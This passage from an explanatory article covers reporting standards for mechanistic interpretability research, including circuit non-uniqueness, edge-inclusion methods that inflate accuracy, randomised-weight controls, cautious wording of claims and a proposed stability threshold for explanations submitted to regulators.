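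The more capacity a network has, the harder it is to show that it contains no other algorithm. Exhaustive search can settle the question in the smallest logic-gate networks, because their ten connections have only 1,024 subsets. A search of a million subsets would cover all of these, but fewer than one in a million of the 1.1 trillion subsets in the widest networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. The same search therefore supports a much weaker claim about a wider network, even if that network contains no other algorithm. For large models, a defensible statement would give the search methods, the number of runs, the prompts and the best accuracy that any remaining circuit reached. This recommendation is also an inference from the counting results, not a standard that those studies propose.

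### What to report

Sheng and Fu ask researchers to state which kind of circuit they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others. A compact circuit and a wider graph that includes the surrounding connections can support different conclusions about the same network. Two networks might also share attention heads but not the connections between those heads, so saying that the networks have "the same circuit" means little unless researchers state the level at which they compared them.

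The level also affects measured accuracy. Some studies keep every outgoing edge from any component that sends at least one selected edge. If a circuit includes one of a component's 200 outgoing edges, this method keeps the other 199 too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this method inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The study recommends the stricter method, and also testing each circuit on the conditions used to find the others.

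It also recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This filters out edges that appeared in one run by chance, but it can also remove a real alternative. Suppose a search of the P and Q network returns P in 60% of runs and Q in 40%. The majority circuit would then be P alone. Publishing the individual circuits along with the majority circuit would avoid this problem.

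*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts more weight on comparisons with networks that cannot contain the mechanism. Its title refers to a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict social emotions. The equivalent control for a neural network is to randomise its weights and repeat the whole analysis. If B randomised networks produce b results at least as good as the original, the estimated p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). If 20 randomised networks produce no result as good, the estimate is 1/21, or about 0.048.

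The paper applied this test to probes that used the activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. This kind of control can show that an explanation reflects something training produced, but not that the explanation is unique.

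Other proposals concern the wording of claims. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could suggest more than the method had established. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure measures ambiguous language rather than false findings. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that authors state whether a claim is causal, how the evidence singles out the explanation and what assumptions that requires. Authors would also test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section devoted to such assumptions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims about minimal circuits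 and a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation gives evidence for each item.

Mahale proposes a numerical standard for explanations that companies submit to regulators, such as the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The company would list every defensible combination of settings, use fixed rules to turn each resulting circuit into a claim, and report the share of combinations that gave the most common claim. Mahale's loosest threshold was 80%, and the GPT-2 circuits reached 41.1%. Regulators could use this figure to identify unstable results, but a high score would not guarantee a correct explanation. If every search method chose P over Q when the two tied, the claim that P alone produces the output would score 100%.
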